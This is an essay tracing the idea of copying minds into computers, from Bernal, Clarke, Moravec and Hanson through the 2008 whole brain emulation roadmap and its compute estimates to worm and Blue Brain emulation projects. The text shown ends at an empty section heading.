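In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal argued that the body had become a burden to people who worked mainly with their minds, since the limbs alone took nine-tenths of the energy in their food. He suggested that people should live normally for 60 to 120 years and then have surgeons move their brains into short, rigid cylinders filled with liquid. An artificial heart, lungs and digestive system would supply each brain with blood, and the surgeons would connect its nerves to microscopes,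 periscopes, radio receivers and mechanical limbs. Bernal called his account a fable, but he thought the first step was possible because experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive outside its body.

If a device could exchange signals with a nerve, it could also connect one brain to another, by wire or radio. Bernal expected some brains to join permanently into a compound mind. A single brain might last three hundred or a thousand years, but the compound mind could go on indefinitely, because older members would pass nearly all their memories to the group before they died, and new members would replace them.

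Bernal's scheme does not involve copying a brain. He came closest to the idea near the end of the chapter, where he wrote that replacing a brain cell with a synthetic apparatus "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness". He gave no argument for this and did not explain what the apparatus would have to do. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*, science fiction writers took ideas from his short book for decades, some without knowing it.

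### Stored citizens and a recorded hacker

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), people live for about a thousand years in a sealed city called Diaspar. They then choose which memories to keep and walk into the Hall of Creation, where the city's computer stores the pattern of their bodies and minds. Many thousands of years later, the computer builds them new bodies, and their memories gradually return. At any time, only about one citizen in a hundred is alive.

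The stored citizens are descriptions that do not think until the computer makes them into flesh-and-blood people again. Clarke had separated the mind from any particular body, but he had not yet imagined a machine that thinks using a copy of someone's mind. He also saw a drawback to storing people. Diaspar has barely changed for an immense time because the same citizens keep coming back, and the novel's hero is the first new person in at least ten million years.

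In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a hacker named Case needs the help of McCoy Pauley, his dead teacher. A media company holds a recording of Pauley's skills and personality in read-only memory, and Case's team steals it and runs it. The recording jokes, gives advice and breaks into computer systems as well as Pauley did, but it can't learn. When Case disconnects and restarts it, it has forgotten their conversation, and it needs a separate memory to keep track of the job. It doubts that it is conscious, and in return for its help it asks Case to erase it when the job is done.

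Gibson adds a different reason for copying a mind. Clarke's citizens store themselves in order to live again, but the people who switch on Pauley want his expertise. Gibson never explains how Pauley was recorded.

### Moravec's operation

Hans Moravec, who had earlier argued from evolution that intelligent machines were feasible, supplied a procedure in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, described it as follows:

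1. A robot surgeon opens the patient's skull under local anaesthetic. The patient stays awake beside a computer that is powerful enough to run a human mind but has no program.
2. The surgeon lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. They map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the pulses passing between the neurons.
3. Using these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how brains are built, the surgeon writes a program that models the top layer.
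4. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly.
5. The patient presses a button. While it is down, electrodes override the tissue's signals and send the program's signals to the rest of the brain instead. The patient should notice no difference.
6. If the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the unused tissue and starts on the next layer.
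7. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand and the old body dies. The program wakes up in a new body.

Moravec expected intelligent robots to come before this operation. He thought they would gain abilities a few at a time, as animals had, and that people would want the operation so that they could keep up.

The operation depends on the principle that matching inputs and outputs at each step preserves the mind. If a program always responds to signals as the tissue it replaces would, the rest of the brain will carry on as before, and the patient will behave normally after each layer is replaced. A short test can't establish such a match, because living tissue changes as it learns. A program might reproduce a layer's signals for several minutes and still fail to form memories the following week.

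The size of the pieces matters too. Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes another version, in which the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so the operation would take 27 years at one clump a second. The surgeon sometimes merges several clumps into one more efficient program. If the merging continued until the whole brain was a single piece, any program with the right outputs would count as a replacement, including Block's table of replies. Anyone who accepts the principle but thinks the table is mindless must explain which inner processes have to survive the merging.

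Pressing the button can't show whether the patient is still fully conscious. The parts of the brain that control speech receive the same signals as before, so the patient would say "no difference" even if part of their experience had disappeared. John Searle imagined a patient going blind during such an operation while hearing his own voice report that he could see. Chalmers thought this very unlikely, because halfway through, the patient would sincerely describe vivid experiences while having faint ones or none, with no fault in reasoning to explain the mistake. That is a good reason to doubt Searle's story, but it relies on a judgement about which errors are plausible, and no experiment of Moravec's type could test that judgement.

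### Whether the copy is the same person

The main objection to the operation is that the copy, even if it thought and acted like the original, would be a new person with false memories of having been the patient, and the patient would be dead. Moravec called the assumption behind this objection "body identity", because it ties a person to particular matter. He preferred "pattern identity", the view that a person is the process going on in the head and body, and survives wherever that process continues.

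Moravec defended this view by imagining a machine that takes a person apart atom by atom and sends the description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate. If a person is their body, the machine kills the traveller, but Moravec thought the traveller arrived at the receiver. If there were two receivers, he thought both duplicates would be the traveller, just as a sentence printed in a thousand books is still one sentence. Killing one duplicate immediately would therefore destroy nobody, but killing one after a year would be murder, because the two would have become different people by then.

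But the two duplicates are separate people from the start. They stand in different places, and if one burns a hand, the other feels nothing. A duplicate about to die would take little comfort in knowing that the same pattern was safe in the next room. Moravec dismissed such fear as a leftover from a time when everyone had only one copy. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a better answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that people should care about whether their memories and character continue, which can happen in two duplicates at once even though the original person can't be both of them.

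The slow operation seems less alarming than the machine because there is never a second person in the room. But Moravec thought a single quick scan would work just as well, and the slow version ends with the same program in the same computer. Small steps can also add up to a large change, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, a later defence of uploading (moving a mind into a computer), imagines people a century from now asking in disbelief why their grandparents let themselves die instead. Its case rests on the science that locates memory and personality in the brain's circuitry. Even if that science showed that a copy would remember your life, it would not show that you would wake up as the copy.

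None of this matters for making an intelligent machine, because a copy of a good engineer could do engineering whether or not the engineer had survived.

Moravec also suggested a way to copy a person without copying the brain. The person would spend years wearing a small computer that observed them and learned to predict everything they said and did. It would soon be able to fool its owner's friends on the telephone, and when the owner died it would take the owner's place in a mechanical body. Because this device copies behaviour, it has more in common with a language model than with an emulation. It would also need far more evidence to count as the same person, since fooling friends on the telephone is an easier test than matching every neuron.

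### Why copying needed no theory of intelligence

Moravec's surgeon understands the brain thoroughly, but Robin Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that copying a mind would require much less understanding. After nine years in AI research, he thought that designing a mind might be among the hardest tasks people ever attempt, and that computers as powerful as a brain could well arrive long before anyone knew what program to run on them.

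He compared uploading to porting software, which means moving a program from one kind of computer to another. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, as long as the new machine carries out each basic instruction correctly. Uploading a brain would similarly mean finding small units, such as synapses or cells, and learning how each type changes in response to its neighbours. Scientists would then record the state and connections of every unit in one brain. They would not need to know how the units together produce a joke or a legal argument.

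Hanson expected that a good enough model of the brain's units must exist, because physical influences are local and brains keep working despite small disturbances. That leaves open how accurate the model has to be. He admitted that early emulations would probably go mad if their makers got something like the hormonal control of emotion wrong. His argument therefore requires a very good theory of cells instead of a theory of intelligence, and researchers who later tried to emulate even small animals have not found it easy to produce one.

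### Wages and population

A new worker normally takes about twenty years to raise and educate. An upload could make a trained adult copy of itself as soon as somebody paid for the hardware. In Hanson's example, a contract lawyer agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy can start in debt and pay off its own computer.

Hanson concluded that wages would fall towards the lowest that any capable upload would accept, both for uploads and for ordinary people in the same jobs. For example, uploaded lawyers might earn $100,000 a year and each need a computer that costs $10,000 a year to rent. If ninety-nine out of a hundred refused to make copies that would earn less than $80,000, but the last was content with $15,000, her copies would keep entering the market until the wage fell to about $15,000. By then, nearly every contract lawyer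 would be a copy of her.

Evolution would thus return, with lenders and employers selecting people who valued life even when it was hard, learned quickly and could get along with thousands of copies of themselves. Selection would also favour uploads who did not mind being deleted. An upload might make a copy for a risky venture and, if the venture failed, regard the copy's deletion as no worse than forgetting a drunken party.

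Hanson still thought almost everyone could gain, because total wealth would rise. Somebody who owned shares in companies that lent to uploads could stop working and grow richer. Hanson advised governments to tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning copying. The arrangement is much better for shareholders than for people who have only their labour to sell, and Hanson conceded that political systems often fail to make such bargains.

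Hanson expanded the forecast into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which "em" is short for "emulation". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who says he usually reacts to Hanson's research with "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about it for years. In the book, most ems descend from perhaps a thousand very productive people, work most of their waking hours for little more than the cost of running them, and typically think about a thousand times as fast as humans. Many exist for only a few hours, to do one task. The economy doubles about once a month. At that rate, a population could grow a billionfold in two and a half years. A human population with nine children per family would need about 14 generations to grow as much.

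The economic reasoning is fairly ordinary once one accepts that skilled workers can be cheap to copy. The weak point is Hanson's condition that uploads arrive before human-level AI, on which everything else depends. Language models have come close to that level, while nobody has uploaded a person.

### Scattered moments

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Copies are slow and expensive, and most belong to rich people who want to outlive their bodies. Egan uses them to take the idea of pattern identity to its extreme. Paul Durham makes a Copy of himself for experiments and disables its option to shut itself down, because earlier Copies of him chose to end their lives. The Copy counts aloud while Durham changes how the computer calculates it. It notices nothing and keeps counting as usual when he puts long gaps between the moments of its experience, then calculates them out of order,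 then spreads the work over computers around the world.

Durham infers that the computer isn't essential. If the Copy can find itself in moments scattered across time and space, it could also find itself in unrelated events across the universe, which he calls dust, as long as some way of reading them yields the right pattern. He then sells rich Copies a place in a world that will keep running for ever, even after he switches off the computer that started it.

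The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. To calculate the Copy at "ten", who remembers saying "nine", the computer must already have worked out what happened at "nine". Running the moments backwards therefore looks more like playing a finished film in reverse than thinking in reverse. Someone who believes a mind can be copied can also insist that each state of a mind must cause the next, which Moravec's operation ensures and dust does not. Egan himself has argued that the universe is far too orderly for the pure dust theory, because minds made of dust could exist without such simple, regular laws.

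### Uploaded lobsters

Charles Stross's story "Lobsters" first appeared in 2001 and became the opening chapter of *Accelerando* (2005). Researchers in San Diego upload spiny lobsters one neuron at a time, beginning with the nerves that work the stomach. Manfred Macx, an inventor who gives his ideas away, calls this "the Moravec operation". The lobsters absorb an expert system (a program of stored knowledge and rules) that lets them use language. They escape through a Russian computer group's website and telephone Manfred for help getting away from humans.

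The lobsters illustrate that copying a brain doesn't automatically produce a clever machine. They are still confused crustaceans, and their English comes from software they absorbed. A copy of an animal has that animal's abilities and also its wishes, which are more awkward for the copy's owners.

The businessman Bob Franklin wants to buy the lobsters from the laboratory to crew an automated factory on a comet. When he objects that they are just software, Manfred warns that people will one day say the same of him, so he had better give the lobsters a contract of employment. Manfred's fiancée, Pamela, who works for the American tax authorities, has heard that the same laboratory hopes to sell uploaded cats to guide bombs. Manfred objects that the cats would wake up inside bombs a thousand times and die each time. Pamela thinks killing an upload hardly counts, because one can always run it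 again. He answers that laboratories will be uploading people within a couple of years, and that it is a slippery slope from lobsters and kittens to humans.

Franklin's reason for owning the lobsters, that they are "just software", has nothing to do with how clever they are and would apply equally to his own copy. This holds even if the law could treat a copied person differently from a copied lobster, as it already treats people differently from lobsters. Stross has Franklin give in, and the lobsters get their contract. In a comment reproduced in MetaFilter's *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), cstross complained that some fans mistake the future in the book as a whole for a utopia, although nearly all of humanity is extinct by the end.

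### A man as a standard tool

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British writer qntm, is written as an encyclopaedia article about a computer file. The file is a 2031 brain scan of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, and is the first copy of a human brain good enough to run. Acevedo agreed to the scan but lost control of the copies. In the story, people around the world use the file for research and dull office work because it is well documented and unusually cooperative.

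Each copy wakes up excited, expecting to take part in a historic experiment, and its operators know from long practice how to keep it working. If a session goes badly, they can start again from the same scan and try something else. Hanson had already written in 1994 that people might alter uploads with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, and rerun the experiment from the same starting point. He did not recommend this, and thought ordinary variation in people's values would make it unnecessary.

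He had also worried that pirates might steal an upload and force millions of copies to work as slaves. In "Lena" people use copies as slaves openly. Hanson's forecast of falling wages assumes that uploads can refuse a job, so wages can fall only to the lowest level that somebody will accept. A copy that belongs to its user earns nothing, and its owner has no reason to choose people who find such a life worth living. Using one scan for ever also has a practical drawback in the story, because Acevedo's copy knows nothing that happened after 2031 and becomes less useful as language and technology change.

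The title refers to Lena Forsén, whose photograph from a 1972 issue of *Playboy* became a standard test image for computer scientists without her consent. qntm later wrote an essay called "'Lena' isn't about uploading", and readers discussing it on MetaFilter connected the story with present-day exploitation and people's use of technology to ignore each other's humanity. The story is still an apt test of Hanson's forecast, because the copy's low cost and reliability make it easy to abuse. Before he died, the original Acevedo called the upload the greatest mistake of his life and asked for every copy to be deleted.

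## The 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation

In May 2007 Robin Hanson joined specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing at a workshop in Oxford on how to copy a brain into a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew on the discussions to write a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. Like Hanson, they thought that copying a brain would require knowing how its parts work, but not how those parts produce a mind. They set ethics and personal identity aside and tried to work out what technology emulation would need, when it might be affordable and which assumptions could prove false.

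### What counts as an emulation

In the roadmap's terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their inner causes. Sandberg and Bostrom put this mathematically. At each step t, a brain has a state x, receives an input I and produces an output O:

$$x_{t+1} = f(I_t, x_t), \qquad O_t = g(x_t)$$

A model that gives the right outputs is a simulation. It is an emulation only if its states also follow the same rule f, although it may store them in a different form.

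*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if you asked it about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the event or admit it couldn't.

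No emulation could follow a real brain exactly for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences soon become large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore asked only that an emulation do something the original brain might have done, given the random noise in its own cells. They described success as a series of stages:

1. A list of the brain's parts, and a complete scan of one brain.
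2. A database that combines the two.
3. A running model that shows basic brain activity, such as the patterns of sleep and waking.
4. A model that behaves and learns like a normal member of its species.
5. A model that resembles one particular brain more than any other, and keeps most of its memories and skills.
6. A model that can take over the original person's job, is conscious, or is the same person.

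*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concentrates on the first five stages and treats the last as too poorly understood to plan for. The fourth stage would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because a human emulation at that stage could learn whatever people can learn, even without any particular person's memories.

### Where the detail can stop

Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that brains have a level below which a summary can replace the fine structure, a property they called scale separation. Similarly, a program that emulates an old games console reproduces the bits in the console's memory but not the voltages in its circuits, because small changes in voltage don't affect the bits. In a brain, a synapse contains many interacting molecules, but a model may need to include only how strongly the synapse passes on a signal and how that strength changes with use.

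Not every system allows this. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect large ones, so a model that leaves out the small eddies gives wrong predictions. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if no suitable level existed in the brain. They also cited an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. This result is a reason not to average over large groups of neurons, but it doesn't show that a model has to include individual molecules.

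### Scanning, translating and running

The thinnest branches of a neuron are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that researchers would need brain slices 50 nanometres thick and electron microscope images with a resolution of five nanometres to follow them. Scanning a human brain at this resolution would produce about 10²¹ voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. A microscope of the time recorded around a million voxels a second, so it would have needed about 35 million years. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that within ten years a microscope could scan with a thousand beams at once. A thousand such microscopes could finish in less than four years if only a tenth of the brain needed the highest resolution.

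Software would next have to turn the images into a model. It would line up the slices, repair gaps, trace the outline of every neuron, find the synapses and identify the types of cell. In 2008 people still did most of the tracing by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. At that rate, a person working without a break would take more than 100,000 years to trace one cubic millimetre. The software would also have to estimate properties that the images don't show directly. Synapses that excite the next neuron often look different under an electron microscope from those that inhibit it, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not know whether the microscope could also show how strong a synapse is.

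The brain model would need a body and surroundings, either simulated or robotic. In the simulated version, the model sends signals to virtual muscles, the body moves around a virtual room, and software turns what the body would see, hear and touch into nerve signals. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing body and room would take less than 10¹⁵ FLOPS, a tiny fraction of what they expected the brain to need. An emulation might have to relearn how to walk, because some motor learning happens in the spinal cord. A copied brain attached to a generic cord could spend months in something like rehabilitation.

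### The table of detail levels

The roadmap distinguishes 11 levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. The table below lists the eight levels for which the roadmap estimates both the memory and the computing power needed to emulate a human brain. Each level covers what the level above it does, but in finer detail.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory, terabytes | FLOPS | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computers |
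|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Individual spikes and synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Electric currents in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Proteins and active genes | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | States of groups of proteins | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
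| 9 | Where those groups are in the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Level 4 shows where the numbers come from. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each. The roadmap allows 10 operations to update a synapse and 1,000 updates a second:

$$10^{11} \times 10^{4} \times 10 \times 10^{3} = 10^{19} \ \text{FLOPS}$$

The roadmap's table gives 10¹⁸, which is ten times too low. Correcting it makes the projected date for level 4 about four years later on the supercomputer trend and about six years later on the other. Storing 10¹⁵ synapses at eight bytes each takes 8,000 terabytes of memory.

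The supercomputer dates are also about seven years too early for a $1 million budget, assuming the roadmap's own trend. The roadmap presents both columns as the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing, but the supercomputer dates start from Roadrunner, which reached 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008 and cost about $100 million.

Most workshop participants expected a level between 4 and 6 to be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was sufficient, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. Going from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the computing power required by about a million, even with the corrected figure, so the forecast depends far more on neuroscience than on the exact speed of computers.

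Hans Moravec had arrived at a much lower figure by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in one small patch of an image. The retina does this for about a million patches ten times a second, so a computer could match it with 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is up to 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

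That is a hundred-thousandth of the corrected figure for level 4. Moravec was estimating the computing needed to do the retina's job with an efficient program, which people could write because they knew what the job was. Copying a circuit without knowing its purpose requires calculating everything its neurons do. Moravec's estimate is therefore more useful for guessing how much computing an AI needs than for planning an emulation. It also assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work per gram as the retina, which nobody could check without knowing what the rest does.

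### Chalmers's argument from emulation

Two years after the roadmap, Chalmers used emulation to argue that human-level AI is on its way:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something prevents it.

By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries. He based the second premise partly on steady progress in biology and partly on the argument from physics that a computer can emulate the brain if it can simulate the brain's smallest physical processes to any desired accuracy. The third premise is hard to deny if one judges intelligence by behaviour, as he did.

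The physics supports the second premise only in principle. Simulating every molecule, level 10 in the roadmap's table, would take 10⁴³ FLOPS, more than a trillion trillion times the speed of LineShine, the fastest supercomputer of June 2026. If emulation requires that much detail, "before long" would require computing to keep growing exponentially for another century or so. Chalmers's argument is much more convincing if the brain has the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed.

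### What a scan might miss

Nobody knows which level of detail is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed emulating a small piece of nervous system at several levels and comparing each version with the living tissue to see how much detail one can drop before the behaviour changes. They also reviewed possible complications and judged most of them manageable. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, might increase the memory needed tenfold, but would add much less to the computing because they change over seconds rather than milliseconds. Quantum computation in neurons would be a profound obstacle, but they thought it very unlikely.

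Their replies address the demand for computing power better than the difficulty of measurement. Adding a chemical signal to a program may be easy, but researchers first have to find out where it acts in a real brain and how strongly. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still described the necessary level of detail as a central, unresolved question, and did not know which proteins, hormones or chemical signals an emulation could safely leave out.

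Another objection is that a preserved brain is inactive, so a scan records its structure but not what it was doing. Sandberg and Bostrom replied that people have recovered their memories and personalities after deep comas, and after nearly drowning in water so cold that their brain activity stopped. They expected an emulation to lose only its most recent memories.

This is a good answer to the worry about interrupted activity. But a person who survives drowning still has their receptors and ion channels intact, whereas an electron microscope shows little of these. Without that information, a modeller has to guess how each neuron responds to its inputs. Recordings from a living brain help, but several different model settings can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, researchers need to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes. Zanichelli and colleagues found that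 datasets combining structure and activity from the same animal were extremely rare.

It would also be hard to tell whether an emulation had succeeded. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training a snail or an insect before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation remembered the training. A generic model of the species would fail this test. They also proposed making artificial brain images from a network whose wiring was known, then checking whether the software could recover the wiring.

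More recent tests are easier to run but less conclusive. In one, a model receives ten seconds of recorded activity from a young zebrafish's brain and must predict the next 30. Another proposed test would require an emulated animal to behave like a living one in a virtual world. A simulation might pass either test without working like a brain. This matters for neuroscience and for anyone who hopes to survive as an upload, but much less for AI, where only the behaviour has to be right.

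### Borrowing instead of copying

The roadmap contains an argument against whole brain emulation as the way to AI. To emulate a brain, researchers must first learn how neurons and synapses respond and change, and they would practise on small circuits and small animals long before they could copy a person. An AI engineer doesn't need a faithful copy. If someone worked out how a patch of cortex learns, and could run the same learning rule efficiently, the engineer could use it to build a much larger network and leave out everything else. Such brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before a complete human emulation, because it requires only part of the knowledge and no scan of a whole brain.

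The main reply is that, as Sandberg and Bostrom accepted, knowing the brain's parts might not reveal how they produce intelligence. A wiring diagram might help an AI engineer no more than a list of a computer's transistors would help someone trying to work out what its programs do. If so, a brain could be emulated before engineers learn enough from it to design an AI.

AI did get ahead of emulation, but mostly because engineers improved artificial neural networks by scaling them up, without waiting for brain maps. These networks started as simplified models of neurons, and the engineers needed even less knowledge of the brain than the argument implied.

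### The roadmap after 17 years

Sandberg and Bostrom expected a lack of computing power and of money for large scanning facilities to hold emulation back. They saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate straight away.

The fastest supercomputers have fallen behind the trend used in the roadmap. That trend implies about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS for 2026, and the supercomputer LineShine reaches about a thirtieth of that. But computers built for AI, which do less precise arithmetic, have improved faster. The 100,000 chips that xAI assembled in 2024 could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ of these less precise operations a second, about five times the trend's value for that year.

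The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that emulating a mouse brain would need five to ten thousand trillion FLOPS and one to two terabytes of memory. That speed is less than half a per cent of LineShine's. A human brain would need about 10¹⁹ FLOPS, the same as the corrected figure for level 4, and one to three thousand terabytes. These estimates assume fairly simple neurons that can't form lasting memories, so such an emulation would have much the same handicap as the recorded hacker in *Neuromancer*. Moving data between chips may slow the model more than the arithmetic does. Even so, computers powerful enough for a simple mouse model have existed for years and nobody has emulated a mouse, so something other than computing power must be holding the work back.

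Microscopes have improved more slowly than Sandberg and Bostrom hoped. Those in a major American project have 91 beams rather than a thousand. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the project plans to use two of these microscopes to image up to ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain. The whole brain is about 45 times as large, and its images would fill between half a million and a million terabytes. Expansion microscopy, which did not exist in 2008, may help. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, so that details once too small become visible under ordinary light microscopes. The method also keeps chemical labels that identify particular proteins, information that electron microscopes mostly do not capture.

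The biggest improvement has been in reading the images. AI software now traces most neurons by itself, and people correct its mistakes. Correcting the map of a fruit fly's brain took about 19 minutes per neuron. At that rate, correcting the map of a mouse's 70 million neurons would take about 11,000 working years. Recent software makes far fewer errors, so the real figure may be much lower, although mammalian neurons are longer and more complicated than a fly's.

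Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping the first worm nervous system, finished in 1986, at $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same project, shows the price falling towards $1 by 2030. Multiplying these prices by the number of neurons gives a rough idea of what a whole map would cost:

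| Brain | Neurons | At $100 per neuron | At $1 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $14 million | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

The summary gives $1 billion as a budget threshold for mapping a mouse brain, which would require a price of about $14 per neuron. Elsewhere it lists the first mouse brain map among projects costing $100 million or more, which fits a price close to $1 per neuron. Nobody has yet mapped a mammal's brain at either price, and mapping is only the first half of the work of emulating a brain.

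The other half, finding out how the mapped neurons behave, has proved harder than the roadmap suggested. The amount of information researchers can record from living neurons at one time has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. They can record roughly a million neurons in a mouse at once, but that is little more than 1% of its brain, and the recordings are too slow to show every spike. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. Light scatters in brain tissue, so this may never be possible in a living mouse. Researchers would then have to infer what most of its neurons do from their structure, using rules worked out in smaller animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* therefore names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

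### Whether it can arrive in time

The 2025 summary suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars each. It estimates that an attempt at a mouse would cost more than $1 billion. It describes human emulation as an international effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, costing over $10 billion and perhaps a decade or more away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

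On these forecasts, a human emulation has almost no chance of being the first AGI, since language models are already close. An emulation could still be first if governments stopped AI development for a decade or two while neuroscience continued, but AI has become one of neuroscience's main tools, so a ban might slow neuroscience too.

Brain emulation could still matter even if it arrives late. Some researchers hope that machines built like human brains would be easier to align with human values. But a faithful copy of a person would also have that person's faults, and people would have to decide how much to trust it.

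Sandberg and Bostrom also considered how suddenly emulation might arrive. If computing power was the last thing missing, people would see emulated mice and monkeys years before an emulated human, and would have time to prepare. If the last thing missing was an understanding of neurons, the necessary computers and microscopes would already exist, and progress from simple animals to humans could be quick. The shortage of data in 2025 looks more like the second case, although a scan costing tens of billions of dollars would be hard to carry out unnoticed.

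Sandberg and Bostrom foresaw that human-level AI might arrive before brain emulation, and thought this would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulating a brain. AI could also make emulation much easier. Researchers already use it to trace neurons, and a system able to run experiments and interpret the results could speed up the measurements that have held emulation back. In that case AGI would help to produce the first human emulation, reversing the order that Hanson and Chalmers had considered.

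## Attempts to run an animal's brain on a computer, from the worm to the fruit fly

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that researchers could try to emulate an invertebrate straight away. By 1986, biologists had already finished a suitable map, the connectome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long. The worm has only 302 neurons, but it explores its surroundings, gathers in groups to feed and learns to associate smells with experiences. Forty years after the map was finished, nobody has made a digital worm that does all of this convincingly.

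### The worm

OpenWorm, a volunteer-based project, tried to build a computer simulation of the worm in the 2010s. One of its long-term goals was to reproduce the worm's behaviour in a variety of environments (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015, *The OpenWorm Project*). The volunteers combined the connectome with models of the worm's body and of the channels that carry electric current into its cells. In BAAIWorm, a newer Chinese model, the simulated brain and body also affect each other as the worm moves. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, calls both projects remarkable given their small budgets, but judges the behaviour they simulate limited and often inaccurate.

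The main difficulty is that the map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or whether the connection excites or inhibits. Most of the worm's neurons send signals that rise and fall gradually instead of firing spikes, so a modeller can't treat them as simple switches. Neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. Recordings from worms show that wiring alone is a poor guide to how activity spreads, as Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

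Researchers also did not know how much detail to include. *c302* (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018) describes software that generates models of the worm's nervous system at several levels of detail, which allows the kind of comparison that Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed.

Attempts to emulate the worm's brain have so far failed, which shows that a connectome isn't enough. Critics of brain emulation also cite these failures to question whether anyone can copy a bigger brain. But the failures are weaker evidence that emulation can't work, because few people have tried and they lacked much of the data. According to Schons, recordings that distinguish single cells cover only about half of the worm's neurons.

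### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started with a far bigger animal, launching the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain in biological detail. In a 2009 talk he said it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union took up related goals in the Human Brain Project, which Schons says had a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade.

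Markram's team measured a sample of cells thoroughly and filled in the rest by rule. They recorded neurons in slices of rat cortex, sorted them into types and packed digital copies into a virtual block of tissue. Software then placed synapses where the branches of different neurons came close together. The team's 2015 block had about 31,000 neurons, as many as in a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex. A later model had 4.2 million, or about 2% of the neurons in a rat's brain. Parts of the simulated activity resembled recordings from living tissue, but no model controlled a body.

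In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter threatening to boycott the Human Brain Project, and hundreds more later signed it. The project's leaders had just removed research on cognition from its core plans. The signatories objected that the project was too narrow, that its management was not open enough and that it would probably miss its goals. Many neuroscientists also thought it was too early to simulate a human brain when so little was known about how brains work.

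A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism in 2015, and the project changed its leadership. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced brain atlases, software and brain-like chips, but no simulated human brain. The protest was partly about money and control, so it doesn't prove that Markram's method could never work. But leaving out cognition made the method harder to check, because researchers who add biological detail to a model need a way to tell whether it is getting closer to a brain, and one obvious way is to compare it with an animal's behaviour.

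### Millions of neurons without a wiring diagram

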